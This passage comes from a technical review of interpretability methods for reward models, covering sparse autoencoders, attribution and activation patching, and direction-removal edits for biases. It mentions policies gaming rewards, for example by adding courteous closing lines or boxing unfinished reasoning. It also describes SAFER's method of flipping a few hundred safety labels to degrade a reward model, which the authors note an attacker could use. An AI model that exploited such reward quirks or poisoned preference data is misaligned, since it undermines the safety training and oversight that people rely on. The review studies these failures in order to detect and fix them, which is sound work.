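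The simplest remedy is to round each concept score to yes or no before passing it to the final layer. In the table above, 0.1 and 0.3 both become 0, and the hidden signal disappears. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc information bottleneck, a constraint that keeps the information a representation needs to convey about one thing and removes the rest. Another remedy is to train the concept scores separately from the final layer. ArmoRM already does this, but its gate still combines continuous scores.

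The underlying network can also introduce leakage. Laguna and colleagues found that hidden states from Llama-3 8B, which was probably pretrained on their dataset, already correlated strongly with the concepts, and that further concept labels helped little. They used Llama-2 7B for their main experiments because it was released before the dataset.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects to removing all leakage. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model with no leakage can't use the missing information and loses accuracy. It also can't fully explain the label, because part of the explanation lies outside the list. The paper argues that some leakage is benign if the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts, and proposes training models to predict well after such corrections.

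That is a sensible standard for a model whose users correct its mistakes, but it is too weak to show that a factor measures what its name says. When the reward is a weighted sum, raising the helpfulness score by one point always changes the reward by the weight on helpfulness, whatever the score measures. If designers need information that their concepts don't cover, a separate term called "other" would be easier to interpret than a "coherence" score that includes that information. Readers could then see how much of each reward the named qualities don't explain.

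## Are features found by a sparse autoencoder easier to interpret than chosen ones?

A chosen feature such as "coherence" has a name from the start, but the model may not measure that quality. A sparse autoencoder instead finds patterns in a network's hidden states, and people then have to work out what each pattern responds to. Researchers hope these patterns will be more specific than broad qualities like helpfulness, and that nobody will have to collect ratings for them. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model, SARM, on this idea. It is accurate, but there is little evidence that people can interpret it.

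### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a hidden state usually varies with many unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than its hidden state has numbers, so it gives them overlapping directions. If only a few concepts are present at a time, an algorithm might be able to recover them.

SARM uses a type called a TopK sparse autoencoder. For a hidden state x, it calculates

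z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder, W_enc, compares the hidden state x with many learned directions. TopK keeps the K highest results and sets the rest to zero, so z lists how strongly each feature is active. The decoder, W_dec, reconstructs an approximation of the hidden state, x̂, from those few numbers, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

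Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4), b is zero, and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Comparing the hidden state with each direction gives 3, 4 and 5. If K is 1, only the third feature stays active, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. Rebuilding it from the first two features would take both of them. Training therefore favours features that can rebuild hidden states with only a few active at a time. The formula doesn't refer to meaning, so whether these features match concepts that people recognise is an empirical question.

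### From features to a reward

Zhang and colleagues trained their autoencoders on hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3 models, using 50 million sequences of web text. Most autoencoders are trained on the hidden state at every token, but these used only the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because a reward should depend on the meaning of a passage rather than on single words.

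They then discarded the upper half of the language model, attached the encoder to the middle layer and added a linear head. The reward is

r = Σ z_i w_i

where z_i is the strength of feature i at the last token of the response and w_i is its weight. They trained the head and the remaining layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and froze the encoder.

With the 8B model, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the autoencoder has 16 times as many features, or 65,536. At most 192 of them are active for any response, so a person can print all the terms that add up exactly to the reward. But that list can be about ten times as long as ArmoRM's list of 19 ratings, and explaining why one response beat another can involve 384 features.

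### Guessing the names

To label the features, Zhang and colleagues ran the trained model on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs, and collected the texts that activated each feature. GPT-4o then described the pattern in each feature's texts and rated its consistency from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). Features that were rarely or never active on the benchmark have no label.

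| Feature | Label | Weight | One of the texts that activated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | The last step of a calculation in grams per mole |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | An offer to answer any other questions |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | Advice to delete the evidence of a theft |

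The weights look tiny, but without the features' typical strengths they don't show which of the four matters most.

Zhang and colleagues support the interpretation by pointing out that the desirable features have positive weights and the undesirable ones have negative weights. But they had sorted the features by whether they were more active on preferred or rejected responses, and training tends to give a positive weight to whatever helps identify the preferred response. As with ArmoRM's ratings, giving the features different names would not have changed the weights.

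One example for the "ethical considerations" feature is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," a polite closing line with no ethical content. The other two warn against asking for sensitive information by email and suggest a discussion of equality and respect. All three could come from the end of a refusal, so the feature may respond to how chatbots end refusals, or to courteous endings in general. Rewarding courtesy as ethics would be worrying, because a policy could earn the reward by adding a friendly last line to any answer. SARM may be especially vulnerable because it takes its features from the last token, just after the closing line.

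The labels also overlap. One sentence about making code reusable appears as an example of both the "calculations and programming" feature and the "general advice" feature. The "derogatory and offensive" feature was active on advice to live frugally and use aliases, which is suspicious but not insulting.

Such problems are easy to miss because GPT-4o received only texts that activated the feature. Testing whether feature 60427 tracks ethics would require ethical discussions without a polite ending and bread recipes with one. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a clear case of a wrong label. One feature in Llama-3.1 8B had the automatic description "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". The texts that activated it most strongly were about podcast guests and houses for sale, and they shared the pair of asterisks that marks bold type. Writers often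 put key features in bold, so the description fits the examples quite well, but the feature detects formatting.

### Turning up a safety feature

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could change SARM's preferences by editing a weight. They used the safety part of RM-Bench to find the feature most associated with preferred responses, then multiplied its weight by a constant. This clearly raised the rewards for preferred responses to safety prompts on a different benchmark, RewardBench 2. Rewards for everything else, including the rejected responses to the same prompts, hardly changed.

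Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because in a weighted sum a larger weight raises the reward only where the feature is active. The experiment therefore shows where the feature is active. Encouragingly, a feature picked on one benchmark was very selective on another. A developer could use this feature to raise the reward for safe refusals.

This evidence doesn't show that the feature represents safety. A feature that detected the phrase "I can't help with that" would also be active mainly on preferred responses to dangerous prompts, and turning it up would produce the same two graphs. Refusals of harmless requests would distinguish the two, because a refusal feature would activate on them and raise their reward, while a safety feature should not. Such refusals are probably too rare among the thousands of other responses to change the overall distribution noticeably.

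### What the benchmark score shows

SARM scored 73.6 overall on RewardBench 2, higher than every model Zhang and colleagues compared it with, including GPT-4.1 at 72.3. They also replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size.

| Version | Overall | Safety | Maths | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 73.6 | 91.3 | 63.9 | 79.6 |
| Autoencoder trained on every token | 71.5 | 92.9 | 62.3 | 72.5 |
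| Randomly initialised encoder | 68.4 | 88.9 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 82.2 | 66.1 | 66.3 |

The paper concludes from the drop of 5.2 points that SARM relies on structured, interpretable features and not just on its size. The drop is good evidence that pretraining the encoder helps accuracy, though nearly half of it comes from the Ties category, which tests whether a model gives similar scores to equally good answers, and the random version did slightly better at maths. But the drop doesn't show that SARM relies on interpretable features. A model whose features began as arbitrary directions still scored 68.4, more than ArmoRM with its 19 named ratings, so a model can clearly score well without features that anyone has reason to think meaningful. The paper also doesn't specify whether the random layer stayed frozen, and if it was trained, it was no longer random by the end.

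The settings that define the features made little difference either. In tests with the smaller 3B model, the overall score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9 as the number of features rose from 8 to 32 times the hidden size, and between 62.0 and 62.9 as the number of active features rose from 48 to 240. The choice of layer mattered far more, with scores of 36.2 at layer 7 and 62.5 at layer 14. This suggests that much of SARM's accuracy comes from the layers below the encoder.

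The autoencoder learned its features from the hidden states of an ordinary language model. Reward training then changed the layers that produce those hidden states but left the encoder the same. If it helps predict preferences, training can alter the lower layers so that a direction that once indicated legal language also responds to confident language. TopK will still select 192 features, even if they describe the new hidden states poorly.

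Sun and colleagues provide some evidence of how far hidden states can drift. They applied autoencoders trained on the original Llama-3.1 8B to reward models that other developers had built from it. In layers 0 to 9, the autoencoders reconstructed the hidden states accurately. Beyond layer 9, the error grew by orders of magnitude, and replacing the hidden states with their reconstructions changed the reward unpredictably. SARM's encoder sits at the middle of a 32-layer model, well inside the range where these other models had drifted. SARM is trained differently and may drift less. Zhang and colleagues could check this by running their decoder on the retrained model and measuring the reconstruction error.

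GPT-4o wrote the labels after reward training, so they are not out of date. But once the lower layers have changed, the fact that a sparse autoencoder found a feature is no longer a general reason to expect it to have a single meaning. A single meaning has to be shown again for each feature.

### Starting with a concept

Studies that start with a specific concept and use an autoencoder to find related features have produced stronger results. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for safety in *SAFER*. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the reward model's own hidden states, which avoids drift.

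They ranked the features by how differently they responded to preferred and rejected answers. If h⁺ is a feature's total strength over the preferred responses and h⁻ its total over the rejected ones, then

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, stops rare features from getting extreme scores. With C = 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores 0.02. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and the 32 features that received a 5 became the safety features.

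Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's on 500 random features. The ratings matched for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. Since both judged the same sample texts, this shows that GPT-4o reads the samples much as people do, but the samples may still not reveal what a feature responds to. For example, GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its score of +0.59 means it was much more active in the preferred, safer responses. It may respond to refusals that explain why a request is harmful. If so, the label has the right topic but would lead a reader to expect the feature to indicate the opposite kind of response.

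The 32 features were still useful as a group. Shi and colleagues used them to find the comparisons from which the reward model learned most about safety, reversed the labels on those comparisons and trained a new model. The table gives results for the smaller of their two models after they reversed 5% of the labels.

| How they chose the comparisons | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
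| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the 32 safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Using features to choose which comparisons to reverse damaged safety the most and did not harm ordinary conversation. Reversing only 0.5% of the preference labels, about 500 comparisons, lowered the safety score to 83.1. The features evidently carry information specific to safety, regardless of how accurately each feature is labeled. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also use the method.

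Cleaning the data had a much smaller effect. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest feature scores raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. With an autoencoder not trained on safety data, removing 4% gave 90.3 and removing 6% gave 92.6, so gains of under two points may be partly luck. An ordinary safety classifier, or GPT-4o reading the comparisons directly, might pick out the same data without an autoencoder, so it would be useful to test one of these as a baseline.

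Sun and colleagues first studied formatting. They wrote 500 pairs of responses with identical wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference. Then they set those features to zero inside six reward models. On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points when the wrong answer was better formatted, fell by 5.1 points when the right answer was better formatted, and changed by about one point when the formatting was the same. The fall is expected if the models had been relying on formatting.

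This is the best evidence here that autoencoder features can identify part of what drives a reward. The pairs isolate one quality, and removing the features has the effect we would expect from their name. The researchers also tried subtracting the average difference between the formatted and plain hidden states, which cut overall accuracy to 48–60%, close to guessing. They therefore argue that sparse features are necessary. But their alternative subtracts the same amount from every response, including those with no formatting to remove. A fairer test would remove only as much of the formatting direction as each response contains.

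The same features can play different roles in different reward models. When Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had found in one model and removed them from another, Tulu, accuracy on the misleadingly formatted pairs rose by 28 points, but overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Tulu apparently used those features for something besides a superficial preference for formatting.

In an earlier study posted on a forum, researchers looked for surprising features rather than for a concept chosen in advance. They trained autoencoders on six layers of a preference model with about 7 billion parameters and listed the features whose removal changed the reward most. They then guessed what each feature meant and wrote new responses to test the guess. The model penalised web addresses and the answer "I don't know", and it gave a correct answer a higher reward if someone added "Thank you.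 No problem!" to it. The main advantage of an autoencoder over chosen features is that it can find features like these, which few designers would have thought to measure.

Removing the features usually closed only part of the gap in reward, so the labels described only some of the cause. The preference model was also weak, and the researchers examined only 2,000 of about 155,000 comparisons, those with the largest differences in reward. They didn't compare their method with reading high-scoring responses and looking for odd patterns, which is how developers noticed the preference for length.

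### When random directions do as well

A reward model can also use an autoencoder's features and still be hard to interpret. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) selected 128 features that were active more often on preferred responses and 128 that were active more often on rejected ones. It measured how far each response's hidden state points along these 256 directions and passed the results to a small neural network, the only part that was trained. This network had about 130,000 trainable parameters, compared with tens of millions for the usual methods.

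They tried several inputs to this network. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Input | Safety | Adversarial safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The complete hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions came within three points of the selected ones in accuracy, and the complete hidden state did at least as well as either. With about 1,000 test pairs per dataset, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points. The information that predicts preferences is evidently spread widely through the hidden state, so a few hundred directions of almost any kind will capture it. Good accuracy is therefore not evidence that the selected directions are the right units for an explanation.

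Liu and colleagues report one advantage of the selected directions. When they used reward models to filter a policy's training data, the selected directions gave policies that scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those from the complete hidden state. They suggest that sparse features generalize better to unfamiliar text. However, their reward is not a weighted sum, so no feature has a single weight that a person could read.

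### Features that detect a finished answer

Several of these methods find features by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring responses, which picks up every difference between the two groups. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the result can be.

Researchers collected 2,000 attempts at reasoning problems from a reinforcement learning run, half with high rewards and half with low ones, and trained an autoencoder on a language model's hidden states for these texts. The rewards came with the data rather than from a learned reward model, but the method of finding features is similar. The researchers then kept the features that best separated the two groups. These features scored 0.79 on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (perfectly distinct clusters). A natural name for them would be "features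 of good reasoning."

However, the full set of 16,384 features scored only 0.005, so the clean separation came from selecting features that separate the groups and then measuring that separation. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text showed almost no separation, even after the same kind of selection.

Nagilla and colleagues then looked for simpler differences. In the high-reward group, 99% of attempts put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% in the low-reward group. All of the high-reward attempts closed the reasoning section properly, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones. When shown one attempt from each group, a classifier that used only these two facts and the length of the text picked out the high-reward one 70% of the time. A classifier based on words and phrases scored 75% on new texts, though neither classifier measures whether the reasoning is sound.

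The features thus seem to track mostly whether the model finished its solution. Finishing is legitimate to reward, but a policy can learn to finish and box an answer without reasoning any better. The estimate for the three simple cues is imprecise, and the results come from single runs, so completeness may not explain everything. A fairer search for reasoning features would compare finished solutions of similar length that differ only in the quality of the argument. The same precaution applies to SARM and SAFER, since preferred responses to dangerous prompts also tend to have a recognisable form.

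### Can a score certify that features are interpretable?

There are too many labels (65,536) to check by hand, so researchers score them automatically. In the most common test, one language model describes a feature from examples, and a second model uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Random guessing would be right half the time. This is a better test than asking GPT-4o whether a set of examples looks consistent, because a description must also rule out texts that don't activate the feature.

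Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this test on partly random autoencoders. A fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and one whose decoder directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points scored 0.88. A limit of 37 degrees leaves a lot of room for learning, so the similar scores are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they first appear. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values, so that chance largely determined what activated each feature, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. A high average score therefore rules out purely random features, but it can't establish that an autoencoder has found the concepts the network uses.

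Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to see how many an autoencoder would recover. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. The TopK design that SARM and SAFER use found 43%. All four mostly found the common features. If this holds for reward models, an autoencoder may miss a rare quirk that matters a great deal once a policy has learned to exploit it.

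The benchmarks that compare autoencoders also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from a standard collection. Two of them, which remove features and measure the effect on a classifier, could give worse scores the longer an autoencoder trained. The automatic labelling score was much steadier, varying by only about 0.5% across repeated runs on the same autoencoder, but a steady score can still measure the wrong thing. The audit could not test the labelling score against known features because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

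Even an accurate interpretability score might not predict whether features are useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders and compared each one's labelling score with how well its features could steer a language model's writing towards a topic. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that in about 65% of pairs the more interpretable autoencoder was also better at steering, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they looked only at the features that steered best, the relationship disappeared. Steering a language model is a different task from finding a fault in a reward, so the result doesn't settle whether interpretable features help an auditor, but developers can't assume from a labelling score that they do.

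### Learned parts without names

Other reward models learn a few components instead of thousands of features. LoRe, a method for adapting rewards to individual users, learns a few basis rewards that everyone shares and gives each user a set of weights on them. In a sparse mixture-of-experts reward model, a router sends each input to a few of the model's small expert networks. A list of five components is far easier to read than one of 65,536 features, but the components have no names, and the data may not determine what they are.

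Suppose two basis rewards, B₁ and B₂, measure detail and warmth. One user's reward is 0.8B₁ + 0.2B₂, and another's is 0.2B₁ + 0.8B₂. A second training run could instead learn the two users' whole rewards as its components, with weights of (1, 0) for the first user and (0, 1) for the second. Both versions give each user the same reward for every response. A reader could recognize the first version's components as detail and warmth, but the second version's components are mixtures that may have no simple names. Adding a third user who cares only about detail would rule out the second version if weights can't be negative, because that user's reward would be 4/3 of the first mixture minus 1/3 of the second. Whether the components have simple names can therefore depend on which users are in the data.

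Experts raise a different problem, because the router may divide inputs by topic. A developer might name an expert "medical accuracy" because it handles mostly medical questions, but it could be scoring medical answers by their length. The inputs an expert receives show only where it is used. To find out what it rewards, a developer has to guess a name from the responses it scores highly, then test the guess on pairs of medical answers that differ in accuracy but not in length.

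## Do the weights inside a reward model show what drives its score?

The head of a reward model has a known weight for every entry of the last hidden state. Researchers can use these weights to divide a score exactly among the layers that produced it, without training an autoencoder or collecting ratings. However, a layer's contribution can differ greatly from its causal effect on the score. Changing the model's internal activity tests that effect more directly, and such edits have reduced some biases but not others.

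### Dividing a score among the layers

Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running hidden state. In a model with 32 layers, the final hidden state at the last token is therefore a sum:

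h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂

Here e is the token's initial representation, and a and m are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in each layer. A linear head calculates r = w·h + b, so the reward is also a sum:

r = w·e + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b

If w is (2, −1) and an MLP adds (3, 1) to the hidden state, that MLP contributes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 to the reward. A 32-layer model has 65 such contributions, plus the constant b.

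Llama models also normalise the hidden state just before the head, dividing it by its overall size, s, and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. Multiplying those constants into w and dividing every contribution by s keeps the sum exact for any one response. But s depends on the whole hidden state, so changing one layer's output also changes all the other contributions slightly. Nadaf's software library, reward-lens, leaves out the normalisation, so the contributions it calculates are approximate.

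The library uses the sum in two ways. Component attribution compares each part's contribution for the preferred and rejected responses. The Reward Lens applies the head to the running hidden state after every layer to show the layer at which the preferred response starts to score higher.

### Contribution and causal effect

Activation patching measures the causal effect of one part of the model on the score. A researcher runs the model on the preferred response, replaces that part's output with the output it gave for the rejected response, and records how much the score changes. As *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) explains, patching can find parts that affect the output directly or indirectly. Attribution measures only what a part adds directly.

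Two simple networks show how much these measures can differ. Each has an early part, a late part, and a hidden state with two entries. The head uses only the second entry. Both networks score the preferred response 3 and the rejected response 0.

In the relay network, the early part writes 3 into the first entry if the response is good, and the late part copies that number into the second entry. In the backup network, the early part writes 3 directly into the second entry if the response is good. The late part writes 3 there if the response is good and the entry is still empty.

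| Network | Part | Contribution to the difference in score | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Early | 0 | 3 |
| Relay | Late | 3 | 3 |
| Backup | Early | 3 | 0 |
| Backup | Late | 0 | 0 |

The early part of the relay determines the score without contributing to it directly. In the backup network, the early part contributes the whole score, but replacing its output has no effect because the late part compensates.

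The relay also shows a limit of the Reward Lens. After the early part has run, the lens would give a score of 0, even though the hidden state already contains everything that determines the result. The lens detects a preference only once it appears along the head's direction, which may be well after the model has computed it.

### What reward-lens found

Nadaf applied the library to ArmoRM and to Skywork, an ordinary reward model with a single head. Each model scored about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

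In Skywork, the preferred response reached half of its final lead about 90% of the way through the network for all four qualities. In ArmoRM, it did so between 64% and 78% of the way through, and the point varied much more from pair to pair. Late layers also contributed the most. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of the three qualities with that many pairs. Skywork's largest contributors were nearly the same for every quality, so knowing which layers contributed to a score does little to show whether the response scored well because it was helpful or because it was safe.

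Nadaf then checked whether attribution predicts the effect of patching. For one pair per quality, Nadaf patched each of the 64 attention parts and MLPs in turn and compared their ranking by effect with their ranking by attribution. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical.

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
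| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.3, and patching the second changed it by 11.5.

Nadaf concludes that attribution is suitable for exploration but can't replace patching for causal claims. The relay and backup networks support that conclusion on their own. The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they come from a single pair, so we can't tell how much the result varies between pairs. Patching every part takes about 30 minutes per pair on Nadaf's hardware, so testing 200 pairs would take about 100 hours.

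### Redundancy or a faulty swap?

Nadaf attributes this to redundancy. A late MLP's output can be removed without much harm because parallel paths compensate, but later layers can't make up for damage to an early MLP.

This can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it, so no later layer can compensate. Patching its output at the last token should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. If the 5.60 is that difference, as seems likely, the effect should have been far from zero.

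The way the library copies activity offers a better explanation. It replaces a part's output at every token, matching tokens by position, and stops at the end of the shorter response. But the head uses only the last token. If the preferred response is longer, the copying stops before its last token, so patching the last MLP can't affect the score. Patching an early layer still can, because attention in later layers carries the altered activity forward to the last token. Earlier layers have more attention layers after them that can do this, so the procedure itself could produce large effects in early layers and small ones in late layers. Nadaf doesn't report the response lengths.

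Matching tokens by position can also garble the input to later layers. The fiftieth token of one response is usually a different word from the fiftieth token of the other. The first MLP's output reflects little more than individual words and their immediate context, so replacing it gives later layers a mixture of two texts, unlike anything in training. Skywork's scores for the two responses in a helpfulness pair differed by 6.4 on average. If patching only gave the preferred response the weaknesses of the rejected one, its score should have changed by about the difference between the two responses' scores. It changed by 30.3, nearly five times the average difference, so unless this pair was very unusual, the model was probably reacting to garbled text.

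The library can check for such damage by measuring how far the patched activity lies from the activity that normal responses produce. Nadaf doesn't report using this check in the comparison. A better experiment would use many pairs of responses that are equal in length and differ in only a few words, so that activity is copied between matching positions in nearly identical sentences.

Another problem with the ArmoRM results is that the attribution explains a score ArmoRM never gives. ArmoRM has 19 lists of weights, one for each rating, and Nadaf uses their plain average as the head's direction. This gives every rating a weight of about 0.053, even verbosity, whose real weight can be negative.

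Nadaf chose the average because no single direction is right for all prompts. But both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so ArmoRM's combined weights for that prompt would give the correct direction. Until someone repeats the analysis with those weights, it is unclear whether ArmoRM's earlier and more variable preferences come from its design, as Nadaf suggests, or from the averaging.

### Comparing concepts with the head

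The head's weights, w, can also be compared with a direction that represents a concept. Nadaf builds a confidence direction from confident and unconfident examples, in the same way as a probe for wordiness, and calculates its cosine with w. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are identical, and a cosine of 0 means moving along the concept direction doesn't change the score.

| Concept | Cosine with Skywork's head | Change in reward per unit added |
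|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 |

Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, so a head that rewards one should normally penalise the other. Here both cosines are positive and almost equal. The positive examples for the two concepts may share some other property that the head rewards, such as being more fully written. It is therefore doubtful that the directions represent confidence and hedging, even though the cosines are exact.

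The last column comes from a causal test in which Nadaf added varying amounts of each direction to the hidden state. The reward rose in nearly straight lines, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a direction. But the library adds the direction at the final layer by default, where adding α units of a direction v changes w·h by α(w·v). The line would therefore be nearly straight whatever v represents. All six slopes are between 2.8 and 3.0 times the corresponding cosines, so they repeat the same information. SARM's weight edit had a similar limitation.

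### Removing a direction

An edit becomes informative when researchers test it on responses whose quality they know. Fein and colleagues did this with a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. They take the direction p of a probe, such as their probe for wordiness, scale it to length 1 and remove the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

With a linear head, the new reward is

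r′ = r − (p·h)(w·p)

Suppose w·p is 0.5. A padded answer has a reward of 4.0 and a p·h of 3, and a concise one has a reward of 3.2 and a p·h of 1. The edit lowers their rewards to 2.5 and 2.7, so the concise answer now scores higher. The edit requires no retraining and has the same effect as replacing the head's weights with w − (w·p)p.

For their test with concise and padded mathematics answers, the table shows how often each of the five reward models preferred the correct answer to a wrong one.

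| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before and after the edit | Padded correct answer, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

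The edit narrowed the score gap between concise and padded answers in all five models, although the improvement in Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant. It did so both for DeBERTa, which favoured padding, and for newer models that penalised it. This is good evidence that the direction affects how these models score padded mathematics answers.

It is less clear that the direction represents length in general. On RewardBench 2, which covers many subjects, the edit reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and response length from 0.61 to 0.07, but increased AllenAI-Llama's from 0.37 to 0.44. Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer responses can be better. But a model can evidently penalise padding in mathematics while giving higher rewards to longer responses elsewhere, and removing one direction doesn't separate these two effects.

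The edit was most effective on hedging. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the edit, the average penalty was close to zero. The models' scoring of hedged answers also became more selective. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama had scored direct answers above hedged ones almost every time. Afterward, it scored the direct answer higher 65% of the time on questions it could answer correctly and 34% of the time on those it got wrong. The hidden state apparently contained information about the model's own reliability that a general penalty on hedging had obscured. The 65% figure also shows a drawback of the edit, because a direct correct answer should always score higher than a hedged one.

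The edit had mixed effects on position bias, a preference for answers at a particular place in a list. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, it reduced the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama's spread remained at about 7.7.

Sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues measured as agreement with an answer the user suggests, was much harder to remove. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the edit reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics problems, the edit raised AllenAI-Llama's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

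Fein and colleagues conclude that some biases are too complex for a linear correction. For sycophancy, how they defined the direction may matter just as much. They built it by comparing agreement with disagreement, so it doesn't capture whether the user is right. Removing it should therefore reduce all agreement, even though agreeing is a fault only when the user is wrong.

They also classify a preference for the writing style of particular language models as complex. To support this, they train a classifier to detect a bias from hidden states, remove the direction it used, and train a second classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the second classifier scored between 0.53 and 0.62 for style, and between 0.51 and 0.77 for length, which they call a simple bias. By this measure, removing one direction erased style at least as thoroughly as length, so the test doesn't support a sharp division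 between simple and complex biases.

None of the edits reduced overall accuracy much. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit and stayed at 70.1% after the hedging edit. The largest losses from the length edit were about two points, in AllenAI-Llama and DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues report that the edited models were statistically no worse than the originals, but they counted any loss of less than five points as no worse, and five points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

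### Changing individual neurons

A more selective edit changes only certain neurons, the individual numbers that a layer calculates. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to remove biases related to five superficial features, including length, with this kind of edit. From 500 RewardBench examples, they found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature. They then fixed those neurons at their median values for every response. If the neurons selected for length carry information about it to the score, fixing them should stop length from affecting the score.

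They edited about 21,500 neurons in GRM, a small reward model, and 1,900 in FsfairX, the model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone. The table gives accuracy on pairs in which the better response has less of the feature, where a bias towards the feature does the most harm.

| Feature | GRM, before and after | FsfairX, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 89.34% → 89.42% | 77.93% → 78.02% |
| Number of paragraphs | 90.68% → 89.61% | 75.63% → 74.91% |
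| Word overlap with the prompt | 89.88% → 90.27% | 82.49% → 83.27% |
| Exclamation marks | 85.57% → 85.57% | 71.13% → 72.16% |
| Bold text | 100% → 100% | 66.67% → 66.67% |

Shinoda and colleagues report improvements for length, overlap and exclamation marks without the usual loss on other pairs, but the improvements are tiny. Judging by the percentages, each gain on length is one pair out of about 1,200, and the gain on exclamation marks is one pair out of 97. Paragraph bias got worse in both models. Simply subtracting a length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy on the length pairs to 85.1%, and lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points when the better response was longer.

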